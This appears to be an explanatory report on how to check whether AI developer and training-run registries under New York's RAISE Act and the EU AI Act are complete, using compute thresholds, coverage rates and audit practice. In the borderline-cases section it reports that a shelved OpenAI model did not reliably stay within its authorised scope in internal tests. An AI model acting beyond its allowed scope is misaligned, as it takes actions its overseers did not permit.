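# Checking whether registries of AI developers and large training runs are complete

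## Registries of AI developers and training runs

A registry of AI developers is an official list in which a public authority records the companies that build the most powerful AI models, or the models themselves. Most entries come from companies that determine the rules apply to them and send the authority a form. New York State opened such a registry in November 2026. The European Union has required providers to notify it of their largest models since August 2025, China runs a filing system for AI services open to the public, and the United States had a federal reporting duty from 2023 until January 2025. A registry of this kind shows which companies came forward, but its contents alone cannot show whether any are missing. That depends first on what the rules measure and what an entry consists of.

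### Training compute and thresholds

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. A program feeds the model data, usually text, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is this whole process, and for a leading model it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The longest stage has traditionally been pre-training on a large and broad set of data. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model for good results.

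All of this is arithmetic, and arithmetic can be counted. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into a model. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The laws discussed here mostly concern the total.)

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate the figure and offers two approaches, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. For the commonest type of language model the first comes down to a short formula:

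training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of a word. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and roughly four more when the program works out the correction. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware approach multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time in seconds. For example, 16,000 chips that are each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and run at 40 per cent of that speed, perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 3.6 × 10^25 in about 65 days.

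The developer, or whoever rents it the chips, knows every input to both formulas. An outsider who has only used the finished model has to guess them.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. New York's is 10^26 operations and the EU's is 10^25. The Commission also treats 10^23 as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model above would have to notify the Commission if it sold the model in Europe, but would not have to file in New York for it. The same 16,000 chips would have to run for about six months to reach New York's threshold.

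Lawmakers like compute as a criterion because a company has to reserve the chips and the money in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will use. The Commission expects providers to make their estimate before a large pre-training run begins. Compute is a cruder guide to danger, because what a model can do also depends on its data and its developers' methods. The EU rules therefore allow for models that pose serious risks below the threshold, and they let the Commission change the threshold. The European Commission (2025) published a series of six scientific reports on general-purpose models that covers compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach as possible criteria.

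Whether a model near the threshold crosses it depends on which computation is counted. New York's legislature counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Commission also counts cumulatively, and includes the computation a provider uses to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. It excludes the computation used to train the model that generated the data. A model can therefore finish its main run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, under the EU threshold, and cross it months later through follow-up work that no outsider would recognise as a training run.

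### New York: a list of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and the final version, after negotiations with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registry is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file.

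The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only large frontier developers to file. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data and general uses, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is a person or organisation that has trained such a model, or that has begun training one and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

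The amendment introduced the revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the test replaced an earlier compute-based definition of large developers and narrowed the group. A well-funded young company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but has little revenue is a frontier developer with no duty to register. It may have to register the following January if its sales grow enough, even if it has trained nothing new. The change has one advantage for anyone checking the list, which is that revenue is easier to trace than compute because listed companies publish it.

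A company meets the Act's location test if it develops, deploys or operates the model wholly or partly in New York, wherever its headquarters are. Selling a model to the public over the internet will normally meet this test. The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing body under state law. Government agencies seem not to be covered either, because the Act's definition of a "person" ends with nongovernmental organisations.

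The law is slightly unclear about when a company must first file. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. But the filing duty applies to developing a frontier model, which the law defines as a model that "was trained" above the threshold. The natural reading is that a company in the middle of its first such run is already developing a frontier model and must file. A company that wanted to wait until the run ended could argue otherwise. The state's AI office could use its rulemaking power to settle the question.

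Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the contents of the statement:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State;
- its owners. A privately held company names everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, and everyone who held such a stake in the preceding five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the bar is 50 per cent;
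- three contact persons for questions from the authorities.

Nothing on the statutory list identifies a model, a quantity of compute, a data centre or a date of training, so a filing limited to that list would not show how many frontier models a company has. The office prescribes the form, so it can ask for more.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model changes or what they reported changes materially. They also share the cost of administering the Act, in pro rata portions that the Department of Financial Services sets. A developer who stays off the list therefore makes the others pay more, which gives them at least a mild reason to notice. A company that fails to file risks, among other things, a penalty of $1,000 a day.

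Section 1428 also requires the office to maintain and publish a list of the large frontier developers "who have filed disclosure statements", without the contact details. The legislature did not require a list of those that should have filed, so the public will have no total to compare the published list with.

The new office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment on 21 September 2026. The state opened the registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must do so. It adds that the state may act against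 companies that do not register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how. On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a published list of filers, and neither does the guide to the Act that the National Law Review carried at the end of November. This is unsurprising because the duty to publish takes effect with the rest of section 1428 on 1 January 2027. DIGIT may still have posted early names on its own site. Until the deadline has passed, a missing name would not be evidence that a company had failed to comply, because it may be waiting until the last week of December to file.

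Developers do have to disclose models under other parts of the Act. A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it releases a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the report's contents, which include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not compute. For models used only internally, large developers send DIGIT summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and state law keeps these summaries confidential. DIGIT may therefore learn of models that the public doesn't know about, but only from developers that already deal with it.

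### The European Union: a list of models

The EU's declaration requirement applies to models. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets basic duties for providers of all general-purpose AI models and heavier duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge.

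The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. A provider that has booked the chips and fixed the size of a run may know before the run starts that the total will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, in which case the two weeks start when it knows this. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission, unlike DIGIT, should receive some information about compute.

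A provider may contest the classification in the same notification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the category from then on; otherwise the classification stands. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, including while the Commission decides. A model above the threshold can therefore be lawfully absent from the list for a reason known only to the provider and the Commission.

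Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risks if it learns of one that it should have been notified about but was not. It can also designate models using criteria in an annex to the Act, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. These can include models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider may request a reassessment, giving new reasons, no earlier than six months after the designation.

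New York's section 1428 has no equivalent power. DIGIT can penalise a company for not filing, but the statute doesn't expressly allow it to put that company on the list. The Commission can use the European power only once it becomes aware of the model, and Article 52 doesn't specify how it should look for one. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, has begun to use its wider powers. It sent its first formal information requests to providers in August 2026, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats as the start of active enforcement.

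The Commission treats all versions that the same provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A company can therefore release three products with new names in a year and have to submit only one notification. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, because it found no good boundary between a small update and a new model. It concedes that outsiders may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release counts as a new model.

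The transitional rules complicate this further. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. Later versions count as the same model, so a product released in late 2026 may still qualify for the delay if its pre-training run is old enough. If a different company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The indicative cutoff is a modification that uses a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

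The Act is also limited to models on the Union market. Internal use can count as placing a model on that market, at least when the model is essential for a product or service offered there or affects the rights of people in the Union. The Act does not cover models used only for scientific research and development.

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. It sets no date for the first edition. The trade-secret clause might also allow the Commission to leave out a model, such as one that its provider has notified to the Commission but not yet announced publicly.

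It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list that Article 52 requires. One minor legal website dates a first edition to May 2026, but nothing on the Commission's own pages supports this. In October 2026, its page on Article 52 set out the duty and linked to guidelines on the scope of the rules, with no link to a list. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which reports the Commission's enforcement announcement of 31 July 2026, mentions a different list, then newly published, of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. A missing link is weak evidence, but the Article 52 page is the obvious place for one, so the May 2026 claim should count as unconfirmed. Outsiders therefore have no confirmed European list to check. The Commission has the notifications and can compare them with other evidence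 if it chooses.

### The American reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

An earlier American scheme came closer to recording training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use" foundation models. The reporting rules were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training activities, how they protected those activities and the model weights, and the results of safety tests. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

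The second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. The government would have had separate declarations of computing clusters and training runs, and could have looked for clusters that no declared run accounted for.

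In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly and to cover their plans for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Companies reported only to the government, and the order did not provide for a public list.

### Where the idea of a registry came from

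In July 2023, before the order, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly published a commentary with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments lacked basic knowledge of the large models companies were building, and should use registration to get it before deciding on further regulation.

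The research group Convergence Analysis developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024), to which Hadfield contributed. The group drew on registries in other industries and proposed that developers of frontier models declare each model's architecture, size, training compute and training data, with safeguards for sensitive information. To make developers register, it relied mainly on a legal requirement that customers use only registered models, which would make unregistered models hard to sell, and secondarily on fines.

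Neither New York nor the EU adopted that last proposal in its filing rules. Section 1428 and Article 52 require the developer or provider to declare, and customers do not have to look anything up. New York also departed from the proposals on what to register.

### Developers, models and runs

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue carries out three training runs in a year, each above 10^26 operations. The first produces a model that it sells in New York and in Europe. The company abandons the second after it passes the threshold but before it produces anything worth releasing. The third produces a model for the company's own research staff. New York's list should contain one entry, for the company, and that entry would be the same if the company had carried out only the first run. The EU's list should contain the first model but probably not the results of the other two runs, since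 the second never reached the market and the third may qualify as research. Two of the three runs would then appear on neither list, even though the company had followed the rules.

New York lists developers and the EU lists models. Neither lists training runs as such, although the thresholds measure runs, and runs leave physical traces (busy chips, electricity use and cloud bills). An investigator who finds such traces has to identify the developer before checking New York's list, and the resulting model, if there is one, before checking the EU's.

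## What completeness means and how entries go missing

A registry is complete when it has an entry for every company, model or run that the rules require to be registered. Together these are the obliged population, and an omission is a member of that population without an entry. If no rule requires anyone to declare a model, its absence is not an omission, however powerful the model is.

Accountants use the word in much the same way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, treats completeness as one of five claims that managers make when they publish a company's accounts. *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, defines completeness as the claim that the accounts include every transaction that should be in them. A separate claim, existence or occurrence, is that the assets in the accounts exist and the recorded transactions took place,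 so accounts can satisfy one claim and fail the other.

### Accuracy and scope

A registry can be accurate but incomplete. For example, 24 companies may have filed forms on which every name, address and owner is correct, while six other companies that should have filed did not. A registry can also be complete but inaccurate, if every company has filed but half the forms contain mistakes.

A list can be complete and still leave out large training runs that fall outside its scope. In the example at the end of the previous section, a company followed all the rules, yet two of its three large runs appeared on neither New York's list nor the EU's. Someone reading both lists could not tell how many large runs had taken place. A regulator cannot fix this by looking harder for omissions, because nobody has broken a rule. The legislature would have to change what companies must register.

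Narrowing a registry's scope can make the registry look better. Suppose ten developers have trained models above 10^26 operations, the law obliges all ten to register, and seven do. The legislature then adds a revenue test that excludes the three that did not register. The registry goes from 70 to 100 per cent complete without any new filings, so the public learns nothing more. New York's $500 million revenue test may have had a similar effect, although the state added it before anyone had to file.

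### The coverage rate

The coverage rate expresses completeness as a number:

coverage rate = registered members of the obliged population ÷ all members of the obliged population

If the law requires developers to register 30 training runs and they register 24, the coverage rate is 80 per cent. That rate gives every run equal weight. Suppose the 24 registered runs used 2 × 10^26 FLOP each and the six missing runs used 8 × 10^26 each. Both groups then used 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP in total, so the registry covers half of the compute. If the six missing runs had barely crossed a threshold of 10^26, at 1.1 × 10^26 each, the registry would cover 88 per cent of the compute.

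The coverage rate also depends on what the registry lists. Suppose ten companies carried out the 30 runs and the law requires a list of companies. If one unregistered company carried out all six missing runs, the registry lists nine of the ten companies, or 90 per cent. If six unregistered companies carried out one missing run each, it lists four of the ten, or 40 per cent. A coverage rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted. For laws aimed at the most powerful models, the share of compute covered is probably the most useful measure, but it is also the hardest to calculate because neither New York nor the EU publishes the compute of individual runs.

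The numerator of the coverage rate includes only entries that belong on the registry. A cautious company may file even though the law does not require it to. If the registry in the example had 26 entries, two of them from such companies, its coverage rate would still be 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. Dividing 26 by 30 would overstate the rate at 87 per cent.

The denominator of the coverage rate, the number of models that belong on the register, is harder to establish than the numerator because the registry contains no information about it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level that the European Commission treats as a first sign of a general-purpose model. Another 126 were possibly above it. The EU does not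 require notification at that level, but if it did, and 190 of the models that belonged on the register were there, the coverage rate would be between 58 and 95 per cent, depending on how many of the 126 were really above the line. Even that range assumes that Epoch AI had found every candidate and that all of them were on the European market.

A coverage rate also needs a date. EU law gives providers up to two weeks to notify the Commission, so some models are lawfully absent on any given day. If 26 models a year crossed the threshold and every provider used the full two weeks, an average of one model would be lawfully missing at any moment.

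### The direction of a check

Suppose an inspector checks each of the 24 entries in the example with documents and site visits, and finds them all correct. The inspector now knows that the registry is accurate but has learned nothing about whether it is complete, because the result would have been the same whether zero, six or sixty runs were missing.

To find omissions from a company's accounts, an auditor has to select items from a source that would include them and then look for those items in the accounts. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, illustrates this with receivables, the money that customers owe a company. Asking customers in the books whether their debts are real may expose invented debts, but it "cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables", even if the auditor asks every customer listed, because the books are the wrong source. For unrecorded purchases,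 the PCAOB suggests selecting from payments made after the end of the accounting period, presumably because a company usually still has to pay a bill it left out of its books. For unrecorded sales, it suggests shipping documents.

Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, gives the same rule in more general terms in its *Application and Other Explanatory Material*. Tests of existence start from items in the accounts, and tests of completeness start from items that an auditor would expect to find there. The rule is not specific to the United States, since an auditor who complies with the Australian standard also complies with the international one, according to AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2009). ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches students the rule using the example of a sales ledger. They trace ledger entries back to customer orders to check that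 sales are genuine, and trace orders forward to the ledger to check that no sales are missing.

For a registry of AI developers, the equivalent of a customer order is anything that exists whether or not the developer has registered, such as a published model, a cloud company's invoice or a data centre. The checker starts with one of these and looks for the matching entry in the registry. If a source included all 30 runs in the example, a checker who picked five at random and looked them up would have a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six omissions. With ten picks, the chance would be 93 per cent. Picking from the 24 registered runs would never reveal an omission.

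The main practical difficulty is that no source is known to include every large training run. But there are few such runs, and PCAOB guidance allows auditors to examine every item, rather than a sample, when a population consists of a few large items. A regulator could likewise examine every company that might plausibly have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

Experienced auditors still test for completeness in the wrong direction. ACCA's list of failings on completeness includes testing the creditors already in a client's books when the task was to look for unrecorded ones, and relying on a comparison between the client's sales figures and its VAT returns. The client normally prepares both from the same records, so a sale missing from one will be missing from the other. Comparing New York's list with the EU notifications has a similar weakness, because the same companies supply both.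 It could expose a developer that had overlooked one of the two laws, but it would do little to find one that was hiding from both.

A company's own assurance is weak evidence too. Under PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, a 1986 interpretation, a written statement by management that nothing was missing was not enough, even combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's internal controls. The board deleted the text for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, but the current standard keeps the principle that asking company staff is not enough by itself. The old interpretation gave casinos and some charities as difficult cases. They take most of their revenue in cash, so an auditor has few outside documents to start from and has to rely on the organisation's own controls. A developer that trains on its own chips in its own building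 presents a similar difficulty, because fewer outsiders hold a record of the run than when the developer rents the chips.

The comparison with auditing is limited because an auditor knows who the client is and can ask for its bank statements, whereas a regulator looking for unregistered developers may not know that a company exists. The European Commission is closer to the auditor's position with providers it already deals with. According to its *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and hand it over when the AI Office asks. That documentation could reveal an extra model at a known company, but it would not lead the Commission to a company it doesn't know about.

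### How entries go missing

The PCAOB requires auditors who find an error to consider its cause, such as a misunderstanding, carelessness or fraud, and expects a wider inquiry after fraud than after a mistake. The cause of a missing registry entry also matters because it largely determines what evidence of the omission exists.

Some companies will fail to register because they do not know they have to. The most likely are firms outside the AI industry, foreign developers without local lawyers, and companies that adapt another firm's model. They have no reason to hide anything, so they announce the model, publish a technical paper and perhaps mention how many chips they used. A checker who compares the registry with public sources should find most of them, and a letter from the regulator may be enough to get them to file.

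Other companies know the law and have concluded, with some justification, that it does not apply to them. The compute figure alone can leave this uncertain, because the RAISE Act does not prescribe a method of estimation and two honest engineers could disagree about whether the law applies. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 180 days. If it estimates that they achieved 40 per cent of their top speed, the total is 9.95 × 10^25 operations, just under New York's threshold. At 41 per cent the total is 1.02 × 10^26, and a large developer has to register.

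The wording of a law can also leave it unclear who must register. New York requires large frontier developers to register, but the Act's penalty clause refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the rules are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until a court or a regulator decides, nobody can say for certain whether some entries absent from a registry should be there.

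In disputes over whether a company must file, an outsider may see that a known company with a known model has no entry, but the decisive evidence, such as the company's compute estimate and legal advice, stays inside the company. Under EU law, a provider that accepts that its model is above 10^25 FLOP but denies that it poses systemic risk has to make that argument in a notification, so at least the Commission learns of the dispute. A provider that thinks its model is below 10^25 FLOP sends nothing. New York does not ask companies to explain why they have not filed.

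A company that files late is missing from the registry only until it files. Late filing is also the only type of omission that the registry eventually records, provided the authority keeps the dates. Section 1428 requires New York to publish the names of those who have filed but does not mention dates, so an outsider may have to save copies of the list at intervals and compare when each new name appears with the date of the company's first large model. The daily penalty gives companies little reason to file promptly. A company that files 90 days late risks $90,000, which is less than 0.02 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and the office can impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a document that the Act requires, and up to $3 million for later ones. That provision seems broad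 enough to cover disclosure statements, though it doesn't name them.

Avoidance means staying under a threshold on purpose. If a company stops a run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations to remain below New York's limit, its absence from a registry is not an omission, because it was never required to register. If many models fall just below a threshold and few just above it, developers are probably avoiding it. That would give lawmakers a reason to reconsider the law's scope, but it would not show that any particular company had broken the law. Some companies, however, may stay under the limit only on paper, for instance by treating later training as a separate project. New York adds later training to the original run and combines the revenue of affiliated companies, so such a company may actually be over the threshold, in which case its absence is an omission.

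The last possibility is concealment, where a company knows that it must register and hides the fact. The company makes no announcement, and its own records are no longer trustworthy. The remaining evidence has to come from others, such as the cloud company, the electricity supplier or the staff. PCAOB guidance for auditors rates information from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than information that comes only from within the company.

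Nobody knows how common concealment will be, but some developers have weaker motives for it than others. A company with a famous chatbot has little to gain by staying off New York's list, which would contain little that the public did not already know. The company would avoid paying its share of the office's costs, but its absence would attract attention. Concealment makes more sense for a developer without a public product, or for one with something else to hide, such as where its chips came from.

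Omissions of one kind are a poor guide to omissions of another. Suppose a regulator compares its registry with public announcements and finds four missing companies, none of which had heard of the law. The regulator now has evidence that some companies don't know they have to register. But the comparison would have missed any concealed runs, because developers don't announce runs they are concealing.

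### Borderline cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a company that sells a very large model everywhere and fails to register. Other cases depend on details that differ between New York and the EU, and the table summarizes the answers.

| Case | Is a missing entry an omission in New York? | Is it an omission in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that its developer never released | The model needs no entry. Its developer does, if it is large and develops or operates the model partly in the state | Possibly, if the developer planned a European release or uses the model in certain ways internally |
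| A model that crosses the threshold through later reinforcement learning | Yes, if its developer is large and has not registered | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
| A model built on another firm's model | Probably only if the second firm itself used enough compute to meet the threshold | Normally only if the second firm used more than a third of the original compute |
| A model above 10^26 operations from a developer with revenue below $500 million | No | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
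| A university's model | No, for academic research at accredited New York institutions | No, if the model serves only research |
| A foreign developer's model | Yes, if the developer is large and offers the model in New York | Yes, if the model is on the EU market, though another company may owe the notification |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of an unreleased model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped a public release planned for October 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. We assume that its training compute is above both thresholds, which is likely for a successor to the company's flagship.

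The model does not change New York's list, because OpenAI has to register anyway. A large company with no other frontier model would still have to file if it developed or operated this one partly in New York. A company that trained such a model in Texas and let nobody in New York use it would not have to file. Lending the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count as deployment under the Act.

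Under EU rules, whether GPT-6.1 Astra needs its own notification depends first on how OpenAI made it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are one model and need only one notification if OpenAI developed both from the same large pre-training run, however much compute the later training took. The version number suggests that they share a pre-training run but does not prove it.

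If GPT-6.1 Astra had its own pre-training run, its lifecycle as a separate model began at the start of that run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) quotes a definition of this run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, which smaller experimental runs may precede. Those experimental runs would therefore not normally need an entry.

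The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to a consultation document on the website of Open Future (2025). The duty to notify may still cover a model that is never released, because it begins in the planning phase, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports, and the European Commission expects notice of models "to be placed on the EU market". A provider that planned a European release in October and then cancelled it would presumably have had to notify the Commission well before October, while the release was still planned. The Commission's files should then contain the model, while the public list might reasonably leave it out. Article 52 does not deal with models that a provider notifies and then withholds.

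Internal use could also bring the model under the rules. The Commission could treat GPT-6.1 Astra as already on the market if OpenAI ran it in a process essential to a product it sells in Europe, though an outsider would have almost no way of knowing about that use.

**Later reinforcement learning.** Suppose a large company pre-trains its only model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company has to be on New York's list. The duty may have begun earlier, because the Act counts a developer who has started training and intends to pass the threshold. If the company decided on the extra training only after seeing the first results, it is harder to determine when the duty began.

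What to count is also open to some argument. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the program then scores them and adjusts the model's weights. A developer might argue that producing the attempts is use of the model and that only adjusting the weights is training. New York counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which more naturally includes both.

In the EU, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP in this way has to notify the Commission, unless it has already done so for the same model.

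In the EU, a company that modifies another firm's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if it uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company can add 1.5 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, even though that training alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the company could neither know nor estimate the original figure, a fallback cutoff of about 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and the same work would make it a provider. A checker therefore needs to know how much compute the original model took and what the second company could have known about it. The cutoff is only indicative, and the underlying test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

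New York's text is less explicit. The Act adds the computing power used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning, so a lightly modified copy of a frontier model seems to be a frontier model too. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. On the natural reading, a company qualifies only if it uses that much itself, so a firm that takes a few days to adapt a very large open model does not have to register.

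A young company that trains a model above 10^26 operations and earns $80 million a year does not have to register in New York. But the Act adds the revenue of affiliates, which it defines by control, so a subsidiary of a large technology company counts as large from the start. A minority investor does not normally control a company, though a large stake with special voting rights might raise the question of control. A company near the revenue threshold may not have final accounts on 1 January for the year that decides whether it must register. The Act also does not define gross revenue. A developer that sells through a cloud company may book the customer's whole payment or only its own share, and the difference could decide whether it has to register.

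The EU has no revenue test, so the same company must notify the Commission if its model is on the European market. A model that is properly absent from New York's registry can therefore still be an omission from the EU's.

New York exempts universities in the state, but only for academic research. A New York university that licensed a frontier model to businesses would probably lose the exemption for that activity. A private university in Massachusetts isn't exempt, so it would have to register if it trained a frontier model, made it available in New York and had gross revenue above $500 million, even if the whole project was academic.

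Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model depends more on the model's purpose than on who made it. A model that serves only scientific research is outside the Act, but a university that puts a model on the EU market becomes a provider, even if it gives the model away. The European Commission exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

A large developer in Seoul or Paris that offers its model to New Yorkers has to register in New York. Releasing the weights for anyone to download would probably also require registration, because the Act defines deployment to include making a model available for copying.

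Foreign providers must notify the Commission on the same terms as European ones. They must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a model on the market. A checker can use these appointments to look for missing notifications, and a foreign developer that has a representative and a very large model but has not notified the Commission is an obvious company to ask.

Sometimes a company other than the model's developer is responsible for a missing notification. A developer may release a model only outside the EU, and a second company may then build it into a product that it sells in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the model then enters the EU market, and the developer is its provider unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If it has, the second company becomes the provider. The checker may have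 to read the model's licence to find out which company should have notified the Commission.

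## How many entries other self-declared registers have missed

Registries of AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured their coverage rate. But several older laws also rely on companies or public bodies to declare themselves, and researchers and auditors have looked for missing entries. The best-documented cases concern data brokers in four American states, employers that use hiring software in New York City, and government bodies that use algorithms. None of these checks produced a true coverage rate, mainly because nobody knew how many entries there should have been.

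### Data brokers

Under Californian law, as summarised in Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments*, a data broker is a business that collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Vermont's registration law came first, in 2019, and California, Texas and Oregon now have similar laws. California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains the state's requirements in an advisory, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). A business that operated as a broker in one year must register by 31 January of the next, pay a fee, and disclose what kinds of information it collected and where it shared them. Each company works out for itself whether it is a broker, much as an AI developer works out whether it has passed a compute threshold.

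Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) compares the four states' lists. The group made the comparison with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. In early April 2025 they collected data from five registries, since California has both a current one and an older one. They sorted the entries into 750 groups of companies and looked for each group in each state. They reasoned that a company that calls itself a data broker in one state may well have to register in another, according to a letter to California's attorney general quoted in CyberScoop's *Many data brokers aren’t registering across state lines, privacy groups say*.

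| State | Groups registered elsewhere but absent here | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 524 | 70% |

Not all of these absences are omissions. A broker that registered in Texas and sells only Texans' data has no duty to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have left the business since. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) wrote in a letter to Vermont that small differences between the four laws can also give a company a legitimate reason to be on one list but not another. The two organisations asked the states to investigate, and did not claim that any particular company had broken the law.

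The comparison also misses every broker that has never registered anywhere. Comparing New York's list of AI developers with the EU notifications has the same weakness, because the companies themselves supply all the lists. The Californian figure could therefore be too high or too low. Of the 750 groups, 459 registered in California and 291 did not. If none of the 291 had to register, and no broker had stayed off every list, California's coverage rate was 100 per cent. If all 291 had to, it was 61 per cent. If all 291 had to and another 250 brokers had registered nowhere, it was 46 per cent. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlaps between lists to estimate how many companies are on none of them, but the published comparison does not include such an estimate.

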